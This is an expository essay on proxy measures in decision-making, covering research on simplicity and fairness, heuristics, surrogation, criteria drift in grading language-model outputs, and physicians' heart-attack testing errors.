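Whether using a simpler model is a problem depends on what it loses. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove that it can lose both accuracy and fairness. In their model, an institution ranks applicants by a score and admits those at the top. A simple score ignores some features and gives all applicants who match on the remaining ones the same value, which is their average. Strong features are more common in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged group, but two applicants with the same features are equally qualified regardless of group.

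To illustrate their argument, suppose a college has 1,000 applicants, half from each group, and only those with both strong grades and a strong essay will do well. In the advantaged group, 450 have strong grades, and 360 of them also have strong essays. In the disadvantaged group, 50 have strong grades, and 10 of them also have strong essays. If the college stops reading essays, all 500 applicants with strong grades look equally good to it, and 74% of them would do well.

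The college could improve on this by ranking the 10 disadvantaged applicants with strong essays first and leaving the other 490 tied behind them. However many it admits, the class will be at least as good and include at least as many disadvantaged students as before. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that every simple score of this kind can be improved in both respects.

Their second result is that ignoring essays creates an incentive to discriminate. When the college reads essays, knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve its predictions. Without essays it does, because 80% of the advantaged applicants with strong grades would do well, compared with only 20% of the disadvantaged ones. A college that cares only about performance then has a reason to rank all the disadvantaged applicants lower, which puts the 10 best of them behind 90 advantaged applicants with weak essays.

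Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on "ban-the-box" laws, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after the laws took effect. One explanation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

The theorem does not imply that adding every missing input would help the disadvantaged group. Suppose the college has 370 places. If it reads all the essays and admits the 370 applicants with both strong grades and strong essays, only 10 of them, or 2.7%, come from the disadvantaged group. If it ignores essays and draws lots among the 500 applicants with strong grades, about 37 of those admitted come from that group, although only about 7 of these would do well. The improvement in the proof instead picks out strong essays from one group only, which requires the college to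 use group membership. The law may forbid this.

The proof also assumes that the institution knows how qualified each kind of applicant is. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that people who have to learn this from data often choose a simpler model because it predicts new cases better. They also mention the cost of collecting more variables. They claim that simplicity also reduces equity, and that its benefits have to outweigh this loss.

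### When simple rules predict better

The psychologists Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that ignoring information can be worthwhile, and that people who use simple rules don't always trade accuracy for less effort. One of their rules, take-the-best, is a way to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure, for example, which of two cities has more people. A person using it checks the clues in order of how often each has been right, stops at the first one that favors one city over the other, and ignores the rest.

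Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison of take-the-best with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues, on 20 real data sets. Regression fitted the original data more closely, but take-the-best predicted new cases more accurately and used an average of only 2.4 clues, against 7.7 for regression. Even tallying, which counts the clues for each side and weights them equally, predicted better than regression on average.

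The explanation lies in how prediction error breaks down:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains on average, over many possible samples of data, because the model's form is wrong. Variance is the error from fitting chance patterns in one sample, and noise is the error that no model could remove. A simple model usually has more bias but less variance. It tends to predict better when data are few or noisy, because a flexible model fits too many of the chance patterns.

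A rough calculation shows how many past cases a bail court needs before a factor is worth including. As in the earlier example about age, leaving out a factor with weight β adds β² to the average squared error. Including the factor and estimating its weight from n past cases adds roughly s²/n, where s² is the variation that the factors leave unexplained. If s² is 4, housing, with a weight of 0.5, is worth including once the court has more than 16 past cases. The pending charge, with a weight of 0.2, is worth including once it has more than 100. A court with thousands of cases would have little statistical reason to leave out either factor if its records included both.

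Simple rules don't always do better than complex ones. In one artificial environment that Gigerenzer and Brighton tested, take-the-best did worse than a version that took account of how the clues depend on each other. They argue that a rule's success depends on the setting. Their comparisons also use outcomes that are of interest in themselves, such as a city's population or a school's dropout rate, so they don't show that a simple rule helps when the measured outcome is a poor stand-in for the intended one. Nor do they show how a rule's errors are distributed across groups.

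The two sides are therefore mostly answering different questions. Kleinberg and Mullainathan ask what someone who knows the truth loses by simplifying, while Gigerenzer and Brighton ask how to predict when the truth has to be learned from a small sample. A simpler model is the better choice when it predicts the right outcome and the missing factors are too weak, or the data too scarce, to estimate their weights well. It can also be better with unlimited data if the label is wrong, as in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' neighbourhood example. In all these cases, the missing inputs would count as faults under the feature gap. A gap can fairly be called harmful when a strong factor is missing and there is enough data to estimate its weight, or when the target is wrong, which no choice of inputs can fully fix.

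### Explanations without a cognitive limit

Bounded rationality assumes that the decision-maker would use the fuller model if it were feasible. *The Bounded Bayesian* (Laskey, 2013) states explicitly that the agent would prefer the larger model if it could be computed. Without this assumption, we can't infer anything about a person's limits from their use of a simple model. Someone with unlimited time and intelligence might still use a proxy for at least three reasons.

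The first explanation is that nobody has recorded the intended quantity. Even a perfect reasoner would leave housing out if the files contained no housing data. Gabaix's κ doesn't distinguish this explanation from limited attention, because it can represent either the mental effort of using a fact or the expense of obtaining it. The difference matters in practice because training judges to think harder would not supply the missing data.

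The second theory is that people follow the measure because someone rewards them for it. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995, updating a 1975 article) describes an insurance company that judged the accuracy of its claims staff by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when the company paid too little but not when it paid too much. New employees understood what accuracy was, but they soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because the company was measuring something else.

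Kerr also describes competency hearings in Broward County, Florida, where psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of 598 cases completed in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fees may have influenced the verdicts, but most people who reached a hearing may really have been incapacitated. A comparison with a county that paid a flat fee would be better evidence.

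Incentives explain why the claims staff used the proxy, but not why the company chose it. Kerr suggests that managers like simple, objective numbers and reward what they can easily see. Universities reward publications more than teaching partly because publications are easier to demonstrate. When an organization chooses a proxy, the incentive explanation often depends on how hard it is to record what matters.

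The third possibility is that the decision-maker wants what the proxy measures. Kerr calls this "hypocrisy" and gives the example of judges who promise to be tough on crime while defence attorneys fund their campaigns. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) offers the more charitable explanation that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A court may want to protect the public, avoid scandal and keep its jail from overflowing. Its model may look like a poor measure of the first goal but be a reasonable compromise among all three. The model would then fit the court's actual purpose closely, even if there were a large gap between the model and the outcome for defendants.

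These explanations predict different responses when one condition changes and the others stay the same:

| Explanation | What should bring the proxy closer to the stated goal | What should have little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Limited attention or computing | More time, fewer cases, a tool that does the calculation | More data that nobody has time to use |
| Too little data to learn from | More past cases with reliable outcomes | More time with the same small sample |
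| Costly records | Cheaper or compulsory recording of the missing quantity | More time with the same file |
| Rewards for the measure | Rewards tied to the intended outcome | More time or information under the same rewards |
| The decision-maker wants the proxy | A change in the decision-maker's own goals | A free and accurate measure of the stated goal |

The limited-attention account also predicts that people will ignore weak factors before strong ones that take the same attention to consider, and that they will use more factors when a mistake would be more serious. It predicts that a doctor with a crowded waiting room will judge risk from fewer factors than the same doctor on a quiet day, and that a model builder will use more inputs as the project's resources grow.

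Some observations fit several explanations. If judges improve when someone pays them for accuracy, the payment may have changed what they wanted to do, or it may have made extra attention worth the effort. An interview about housing gives the judge a missing fact but also more time to think. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to vary time, information and rewards separately.

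The last explanation is the easiest to misuse, because anyone can claim that a decision-maker wanted whatever they did, so it needs independent evidence of their goals. The most informative test is to offer the intended measure free and in a form that takes no extra effort to use. Someone held back by limits or missing records should accept it, while someone who refuses either prefers the proxy or has rewards that depend on it. Changing the rewards can show which.

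## Experiments on measures, goals and stating what one wants

In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) found that nearly everyone in an experiment on pollution policy gave a proxy too much weight, even by their own standards. Limited attention can explain why people give a factor too little weight, but not why they give it too much.

### Illness and emissions

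The participants valued pollution control policies twice. In one set of questions, the policies differed in cost and in how much illness the pollution caused. In the other, they differed in cost and in the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Decision analysts call illness a fundamental attribute, because it matters for its own sake, and emissions a proxy attribute.

Because the same people answered both sets of questions, the researchers could compare the weight each person gave to emissions with the weight that person's answers about illness implied. The standard was expected utility theory, the usual theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Under this theory, a person should value each amount of illness that a level of emissions might cause, then average those values according to their probabilities. Almost all the participants gave emissions more weight than their answers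 about illness implied. The bias was large, and in a simulated policy decision they lost a substantial part of the value they could have had because of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the policies cost between $0 and $100 million and lead to between 0 and 1,000 cases of illness, and a participant would pay $50,000 to prevent one case. Preventing all 1,000 cases is worth $50 million to her, half the full range of cost. Now suppose she sees each policy's emissions instead of its cases of illness. The illness has other causes too, so the average number of cases rises only from 300 at the lowest emissions to 500 at the highest.

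| What she sees | Cases between best and worst | Value to her of going from worst to best | Correct weight relative to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness | 1,000 | $50 million | 0.5 |
| Emissions | 200 on average | $10 million | 0.1 |

If she still treats health as half as important as cost, she will pay up to $50 million for the lowest emissions, or $250,000 per case, which is five times her own figure. She would therefore approve a $30 million policy that is worth only $10 million to her.

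Fischer and colleagues call this the relative importance model. People set weights from a general attitude about which goals matter more, and that attitude stays the same when a proxy replaces the goal. They compared it with a best guess model, in which people act as if emissions will cause the most likely amount of illness, and a worst case model, in which people act as if emissions will cause the worst possible amount. In the example, the best guess would produce no error if the most likely number of cases were also the average. Thinking of the worst case would produce some error. If high emissions could cause as many as 900 cases and low emissions no more than 400, the participant would pay $25 million. The results strongly favoured the relative importance model.

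This points to a problem with how people state trade-offs. "Health is half as important as cost" has no definite meaning until someone says how much health and how much cost. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) states that, other things being equal, people should give an attribute more weight when the available options differ more on it. A participant who had worked out a price per case could have used arithmetic to convert it into a price for emissions, but one who had only a general attitude could not.

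Other research also suggests that people often lack a fixed set of trade-offs they can report. *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task* (Huber, Ariely and Fischer, 2002) starts from the finding that people express different preferences among the same options when the task changes, for example from choosing to rating.

A bail judge could make the same mistake. A judge who believes public safety matters most may give the most weight to whatever in the file indicates safety, such as past arrests, without asking how much one more arrest changes the risk. More information would not correct this, because the mistake is in how the judge weighs the information.

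Some participants in the pollution experiment may have given emissions extra weight because emissions can damage forests and lakes as well as health. That would be reasonable, but the calculation would count it as a bias because it treats emissions only as a sign of illness. Such concerns seem unlikely to explain a large and nearly universal effect, but using a proxy with no value of its own, such as a test score, would make the experiment cleaner.

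### Measures given as numbers

Proxies are often numbers, while the information they leave out is described in words. For example, a judge may see a risk score of 4 out of 6 next to a written remark about the defendant's family. Chang et al. (2024), in *Does Counting Change What Counts?*, tested whether this difference in format alone affects choices.

Chang et al. ran 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants on managerial, policy and consumer decisions. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. In a typical task, participants chose between two employees, one more likely to advance and the other more likely to stay. The researchers randomly chose which quality to present as a number and which to present in words or as a picture. Participants shifted towards the employee who was better on the quality shown as a number,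 an effect Chang et al. call quantification fixation.

Random assignment matters because, outside the laboratory, people may count the things they care about most, so a preference for numbers could be sensible. In these experiments, the same quality had more influence when it was the one given a number. A court that adopts a numerical score may therefore give the facts behind it more weight than it would give the same facts in a written report, even if nobody decides that they deserve it.

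### Surrogation

In surrogation, people treat a measure as if it were the goal it was chosen to represent. For instance, a manager whose job is to satisfy customers may come to think that the customer survey score is customer satisfaction, and then has no reason to ask what the survey doesn't measure.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, named the phenomenon surrogation and studied it in two experiments on pay. People paid on a single measure of a strategic goal were more prone to surrogation than people paid on several measures of the same goal. The researchers had predicted this from Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory of attribute substitution, in which people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager asked "Are our customers satisfied?" may instead answer "What is the survey score?" When several scores disagree,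 it is harder to mistake any one of them for the goal.

People still tended to favour the measure when the incentive was gone, and also when doing so meant giving something up. Kerr's alternative explanation, that people pursue the measure for the reward without being confused about it, doesn't predict this by itself.

Some experiments do not separate surrogation from a response to pay. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) asked 80 online workers to imagine managing a city's water treatment plant and to choose one of nine ways to treat the water. All nine met the quality standard, but the options that saved more money left more microorganisms in the water. Half of the workers received a fixed $5, and the other half a share of the savings. On a scale from 1 to 9, the average choice was 4.56 with fixed pay and 6.98 with the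 bonus. Akinyele interprets this as surrogation. But each step up the scale also raised the bonus, so people who fully understood the effect on water quality could have made the same choices for the money.

The same experiment varied the city council's culture. Some participants read that the council was rigid and wanted savings regardless of a consultant's warnings, while others read that it was flexible and took them into account. Participants noticed the difference, but their choices barely changed, averaging 6.03 under the rigid council and 5.58 under the flexible one. With 40 people in each group, a difference this small could easily be due to chance, but the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

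Incentives may contribute to people confusing a measure with the goal it stands for. The accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley found that people whose pay depended on a measure first distorted their decisions to raise it, and that this distortion changed their beliefs about how the measure affected the outcome. They may have adjusted their beliefs to fit what they had already done. Asking people to explain their decisions in words reduced both the distortion and the surrogation. If Bentley is right, managers may still believe in the old measure after their firm corrects a bad bonus scheme.

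Pay may not be necessary for surrogation. In an experiment by Paul Black, Thomas Meservy, William Tayler and Jeffrey Williams, managers surrogated on a measure simply because they had received it, although they knew it counted no more than other measures towards their pay. This fits the finding of Chang et al. that people give a number more weight just because it is a number.

### Ways to reduce surrogation

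Involving people in setting a goal might make them less likely to confuse a measure with the goal, which is called surrogation. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013) found that people who chose the strategy themselves surrogated less. To their surprise, they did not find the same benefit when people deliberated about the strategy without choosing it. They conclude that choosing the strategy appears to be necessary and sufficient for reducing surrogation. It can be necessary only among the forms of involvement they tested, since their own earlier experiments reduced surrogation by paying people on several measures.

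The result is a problem for organizations that consult their staff about goals that someone else then sets. It also bears on bail decisions, where the people who use a risk tool usually did not choose what it predicts. A judge given a finished tool is in a similar position to the participants who had no say in the strategy, so a meeting to discuss the tool's purpose might not change much. But this extrapolates from managers to judges, and no one in the experiment was deciding about another person's freedom.

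Another approach is to let people change the measures. Kelly Wang, Mandy Cheng and Linda Chang tested this in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), an experiment about investment in new products. They independently varied whether the system of measures was flexible and whether the business environment was changing quickly, and compared all four combinations. Flexibility significantly reduced surrogation when the environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another.

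UNSW Business School's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, an article about the study, illustrates the idea with a car company that measures innovation by the number of new features in each model. With a flexible system, managers who notice that customers now care about after-sales service can add a measure for it. The researchers think that inviting managers to change a measure makes them ask whether it is a good one, which reminds them that the measure is not the strategy. The article recommends flexible measures to organizations in general, which goes further than the experiment. In a stable setting, people may have little reason to question a measure, even when they are free to change it. The article also does not discuss the risk that managers who can change the measures could choose ones that make themselves look good.

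The article's best-known example of surrogation is Wells Fargo, the American bank that opened 3.5 million unauthorised accounts while trying to increase the number of accounts per customer. This is a doubtful example of an unconscious bias, because an employee who opens an account without the customer's knowledge can hardly believe that it improves the relationship with that customer. Senior managers who saw only the totals could have believed it, so surrogation is a more plausible explanation of their mistake than of the employees' conduct.

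Black, Kirwan and colleagues (2024), in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, looked for evidence in the brain that surrogation is a mental shortcut. They used functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, while people read phrases that described either measures or strategic goals. Brain areas that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones were more active for measures, while areas that respond more to abstract words were more active for goals. This supports the idea that a survey score is easier to think about than customer satisfaction because it is more concrete.

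Greater brain activity and slower responses were also associated with less surrogation. Black and colleagues take this as evidence that mental effort can reduce surrogation. However, people who respond slowly may differ in other ways, such as being more careful or more familiar with business.

### Criteria that change during grading

Surrogation experiments give participants a stated goal and a measure for it. Decision-makers often have to work out the goal themselves, and Naggita and Aguma suggest that difficulty in articulating it is one cause of the proxy gap. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people try to work out and articulate what they wanted.

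All nine participants had built products that use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their task was to write automatic checks for the output of one such model, which had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe each in a sentence. They used a tool called EvalGen, which suggested criteria for a good answer, and they could edit, delete or add to these criteria. They then marked a sample of answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen searched for checks that agreed with their marks.

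The participants' criteria kept changing as they graded. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad answers, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any answer in which the model had picked out something other than a proper noun. After seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this change criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but they find out what their criteria are by grading.

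Putting a criterion into words didn't settle its meaning either. All the participants had a rule against hashtags in the answers. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant meant that the model should not pick out Nike at all, while another wanted it to pick out Nike but drop the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check for the hash character, and the check matched only the second participant's grades. A bail court has the same problem if two judges ask for a measure of "flight risk" but have different behaviour in mind.

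Grades can also hide a change of mind. One participant twice gave a thumbs-down to an answer that did not seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Anyone who later used those grades as ground truth would see a consistent standard that the grader no longer held. Asked whether the finished checks agreed with their grades, participants gave scores of 1 to 6 out of 7, averaging 3.8. Shankar and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to people's uncertainty about their own criteria.

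Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have been enough for the criteria to settle, although participants had at most 40 minutes and only three went back for another round. People were adapting their criteria to the answers in front of them, and a new model would produce different answers. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme when they see which mistakes are common, and to courts having to reconsider what a rule means as new cases arise.

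Criteria drift covers two changes that affect the proxy gap differently. Someone who adds a criterion after seeing an unexpected kind of error has learned more about what they want and moved closer to the intended model as purpose. But a person who relaxes "all proper nouns" to "most proper nouns" may have learned that the original rule was too strict, or may have settled for what the model can do, much as Simon's house seller lowers the minimum price when good offers are scarce. The grades alone do not show which happened.

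The study was also limited because it had no comparison group and the participants were working on someone else's task. Six of the nine used the supplied instructions unchanged, so part of the drift may have come from working out what the researchers wanted. Many decision-makers face the same problem, such as court officials and data scientists, who often have to interpret a purpose that a legislature or a client has set.

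In a test without participants, members of the research team graded 100 product descriptions written by a language model, chose criteria, and had EvalGen build checks from them. Four checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions. An older, fully automatic system produced nine checks, which caught 49%. Each set wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of 84 medical conversations, the two systems did equally well, and each caught only a third of the bad ones. Since the team both chose the criteria and decided which outputs were bad, the test suggests how much clear criteria can help when the people choosing them already know what they want.

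Drift is less of a problem when there is a correct answer before grading begins. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether AI agents can work out a social norm by interacting with others. The researchers wrote down each norm in advance, and a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 70,000 stated beliefs about the norms from 1 to 7. To check the grader, the researchers showed 30 people the norm, the agent's belief, and the grader's score and reasons, and asked whether they agreed, which they generally did.

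This is a weak check, because people who have already seen a score and a plausible reason for it may accept a judgement they would not have reached themselves. It would be better to have them score the beliefs first and then compare the scores. The setting is also an easy one for a rubric, because the written norm defines what a correct belief is. A court judging whether a defendant is dangerous, or a company judging whether an answer is helpful, has no such text to compare with.

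### Describing facts and judging violations

Even a clear rule with agreed criteria can produce different results depending on the question people answer. Suppose a school bans clothing with any of three features. It could ask people whether an outfit breaks the rule, or it could ask whether each feature is present and apply the rule itself. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that these two methods give different answers, although logically they should give the same one.

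The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or pieces of text. Twenty online workers described each item by answering yes or no for each feature, without seeing the code. Another 20 saw the code, said whether the item broke it, and then gave their reasons. If a worker in the descriptive group said yes to any of the three features, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that worker.

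The descriptive method found more violations under all four codes. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different results for 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63% of the meals that people found hard to classify.

The researchers told a further group about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, but still asked only about the features. This tested whether people who saw the rule judged differently because they knew more about the situation, since an outfit that shows a lot of skin for an office might not do so for a party. The further group's answers also differed from direct judgements of violations. Wording the question in terms of compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, nor did asking for the verdict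 after the features instead of before.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a judgement could do harm. Calling a medium-sized dog "large" is just a poor description, but saying it breaks a rule could mean that its owner loses it. People who see the rule may therefore want more certainty before they say a dog breaks it. The experiment did not measure how much people worried about harm, so this remains a hypothesis.

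The way the researchers combined the answers may also have contributed. If people mistakenly answer yes to each of three questions 5% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, about 14% of acceptable items will be counted as violations. Someone who judges the item as a whole doesn't face this build-up of errors. The build-up is probably not the full explanation, because 11 of the 12 individual features also received more yes answers in the descriptive group. But the workers who saw the rule picked out features as reasons for a verdict, so the two sets of feature answers are not fully comparable. A school that used the descriptive method would have the same build-up of errors, whatever its workers thought about harm.

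The difference carried over when Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on each kind of label and tested them against people's direct judgements of violations. The models trained on descriptions were less accurate and more likely to call an acceptable item a violation. The loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from corrupting 20% to 40% of the labels or discarding 50% to 95% of the training data.

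Whether this is a proxy gap depends on the model's purpose. Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgements as correct because they have in mind systems meant to reproduce human judgement. A school that wants strict and uniform enforcement could reply that the workers who saw the rule were too lenient. But the school would have to say so, and a model builder who buys cheap descriptive labels may never ask what the school wants. The features and the written rule are the same for both kinds of label, so comparing lists of inputs would not reveal the problem.

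### Past experience and bias

The experiments give less support to past experience as a cause of the proxy gap. Naggita and Aguma cite psychological studies for it, including two on decision-making. Ásgeir Juliusson, Niklas Karlsson and Tommy Gärling (2005) examine how past investments and future returns affect decisions about whether to continue a project. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff (2007) present a set of tests of decision-making skill and find that people with lower scores report more bad outcomes in their lives. Both studies are relevant to how well people decide, but neither tests whether experience leads someone to judge other people by the wrong things.

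Experiments in legal psychology come closer to testing Naggita and Aguma's claim. Balagopalan and colleagues describe studies by Keith Holyoak and others in which people read complex, ambiguous evidence like that in a trial. As they moved towards a verdict, their view of the facts shifted to support it. A judge who begins to think a defendant is unreliable might start to see an ambiguous missed hearing as deliberate. This is evidence that a conclusion can bias how people see the facts, but the conclusion came from the case itself, not from the person's earlier experience. To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign people different histories of past cases and then see which facts they ask for in a new one.

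### From participants to officials and firms

Random assignment, as in the study by Chang et al., makes experiments good at showing what causes what. Experiments can also provide a standard of comparison that real decisions lack. Fischer and colleagues knew how much weight each participant gave to illness, but no court has a record of how much weight a judge gives to each missed hearing.

The size of an effect is harder to transfer from these experiments to real decisions. A real manager of a water plant has engineers to consult, residents who might complain and years of experience with the measures, while an online worker only imagines the job for a few minutes. That experience could make the measures' faults more obvious, or make the measures so familiar that nobody questions them. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that their online workers' judgements may vary less than those of the wider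 population, and recommend repeating the work with experts.

The surrogation experiments also start after someone has chosen the measure, so they show how people treat it but not why an organization adopted it. In real firms, the confusion of measure and goal may be intentional. Jeff Reinking and two colleagues interviewed or surveyed 27 managers about dashboards, the screens that display a firm's key measures. They concluded that senior executives designed the dashboards so that managers below them would treat the measures as the strategy. These executives may understand the difference and still want their staff to ignore it, because a clear target is easier to act on than a broad goal. A laboratory task that tests only the staff would not detect that the executives' decision had caused the surrogation.

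## Records of decisions by doctors and judges

Hospitals and courts keep records of what their doctors and judges decided and, in many cases, what happened next. To look for mistakes in these decisions, researchers train an algorithm to predict an outcome, such as a heart attack or a missed hearing, from the information on file before the decision. Then they check for decisions that don't fit the predicted risk, such as a doctor sending a high-risk patient home without a test.

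The doctor in this example may have known something that isn't on file, such as how the patient looked, or may have had another goal, such as sparing a frail patient an invasive procedure. The doctor misjudged the risk only if neither is true. The algorithm can pick out cases worth examining, but researchers need other evidence to find out whether the doctor's decision or the algorithm's prediction was right.

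### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, applied this method to tests for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. Their data covered 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients at a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors need an invasive procedure, catheterization, to confirm a blockage, and they sometimes do a stress test of the heart first. The hospital's doctors ordered at least one of these tests after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients were then treated.

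The algorithm used 16,405 facts about each patient. Its label was a proxy for having a blockage, since it recorded whether a tested patient received a stent (a tube that reopens the artery) or open-heart surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that this does not produce their results, because if doctors treat too many people, tests look more useful than they are, which would hide over-testing. They measured under-testing from patients' later health instead.

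Over-testing is easier to establish because every tested patient has a result. About 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk received treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. The tests cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, which is below the common limit of $150,000, but the figure was about $1.35 million in the lowest-risk fifth. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that 62% of individual tests exceeded the limit.

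Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the group with the highest predicted risk. The rest have no test results, and their doctors may have had good reasons not to test them. Some patients had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, which the main algorithm did not use. When the researchers added these recordings, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients, so the doctors had useful information that the algorithm lacked.

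Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore checked what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage or blockage. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event reaches 2%. The rate among all eligible untested patients was 1.1%. In the two highest-risk groups, which made up just under 1% of the untested, it was 8.3%, so these patients were at high risk regardless of what their doctors had seen.

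A doctor could have recognised the danger but decided that the patient was too frail for treatment. Even then, a doctor who suspects a blockage will order an ECG, which is cheap and non-invasive. Doctors apparently didn't suspect a heart problem in the highest-risk patients who had neither a test nor an ECG, yet 4.3% of those patients had one of these events within 30 days.

### Differences between shifts

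Chance largely determines which staff are on duty when a patient arrives, and staff on some shifts test more than staff on others. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used these differences as a natural experiment, adjusting for time of arrival and predicted risk. Patients on different shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, and differed very slightly in predicted risk. On average, more testing had no detectable effect on health. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, the death rate within a year was about 2.5 percentage points lower, or about a third lower, on the shifts with the most testing than on those with the least.

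This supports the finding of under-testing, but the effect on deaths seems too large to be explained by testing alone. In one example from the study, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance on those that tested least. Three extra tests per 100 patients could hardly prevent two or three deaths, since many tests find nothing to treat and treatment does not save everyone. Another calculation in the study groups shifts differently and gives a difference in testing of 26.5 percentage points, which makes the effect on deaths less surprising.

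The estimate may be too high by chance, or because shifts that test more also give better care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better care would have helped a broader range of patients. But high-risk patients have the most deaths to prevent, so the effect of better care could also appear mainly among them.

The researchers repeated the first two parts of the analysis on 4.4 million visits by patients with Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. They classed 52.6% of tests as over-testing and estimated that the missing tests equalled at least 17.9% of the number done. These records had no ECGs or shift times, so they confirm the pattern but are less useful than the hospital data for ruling out private information.

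Paying doctors for each test could explain some over-testing. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, a doctor orders a test when the perceived risk is above a threshold, and payment lowers that threshold. A doctor who judged risk correctly would then test too many people but would still test all the high-risk patients who could benefit. In this model, only errors in perceived risk can explain why doctors test low-risk patients and also miss high-risk ones.

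On shifts with less testing, doctors tested a smaller share of both low-risk and high-risk patients. In the quarter of shifts with the most testing, they tested 3.0% of the lowest-risk patients and 32.3% of the highest-risk ones. In the quarter with the least testing, they tested 0.4% and 5.8%. Paying doctors to order fewer tests could therefore reduce waste but also leave more heart attacks undetected.

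### Too simple a model of risk

Mullainathan and Obermeyer then tested whether doctors use a simpler model of risk than the one that best predicts test results. They did this in four steps:

1. They used LASSO, a statistical method that selects useful inputs, to build a series of models that predicted test results. Each used a fixed number of facts, up to 1,500.
2. They checked how well each model predicted results for new patients. Predictions improved up to 224 facts and then got worse, because the larger models fitted chance patterns.
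3. They checked how well the same models predicted which patients the doctors tested. The best model for this used only 49 facts.
4. They tested whether the extra information in the 224-fact model was related to doctors' decisions and to test results.

For the last step, let S be a patient's risk according to the 49-fact model and C the risk according to the 224-fact model. T records whether the doctor ordered a test, and Y whether a tested patient received treatment. The two equations, leaving out the error terms, are:

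T = β₀ + β₁S + β₂(C − S)

Y = γ₀ + γ₁S + γ₂(C − S)

If doctors use only the simple model, β₂ should be zero and γ₂ should be positive. The estimate of β₂ was very small and statistically insignificant, while γ₂ was positive and highly significant. When two patients had the same risk according to the simple model, doctors were no more likely to test the one with the higher risk according to the complex model, although testing that patient was more likely to lead to treatment.

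The doctors mostly weighted the 49 facts sensibly. The errors came largely from what the simple model left out. Of the high-risk patients who went untested, 74.2% were among the 20% of patients whose risk the simple model understated most.

Gabaix's theory of limited attention predicts this result, since his decision-maker ignores factors that matter little individually. Doctors don't necessarily consider exactly 49 facts, though. Many of the facts overlap, so a different set might predict their decisions equally well, and doctors also use information that isn't on file. The result doesn't show whether doctors find the ignored facts too hard to weigh or lack the time to look them up. An experiment that put old laboratory results on the doctor's screen could help separate the two explanations.

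Lack of data is another possible explanation. Only about one visit in 240 led to both a test and treatment for a blockage, so each doctor has few cases from which to learn the weaker signs. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that someone with few cases may predict better with a simpler model. The hospital had 5,188 tested visits in its training data, enough to support a model that used 224 facts. Its doctors may therefore have been using the best model they could learn alone, even though the hospital could have given them a better one.

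More experienced doctors matched tests to risk better. With each year since finishing their training, they tested the highest-risk patients 0.58 percentage points more often and the lowest-risk patients 0.04 points less often. This correlation may not mean that doctors improve with experience, because less accurate doctors may be more likely to leave the job. Still, it doesn't support Naggita and Aguma's suggestion that past experience is a cause of the gap.

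### Chest pain and other typical symptoms

Doctors gave some facts too much weight. Patients who came in with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than other patients with the same predicted risk.

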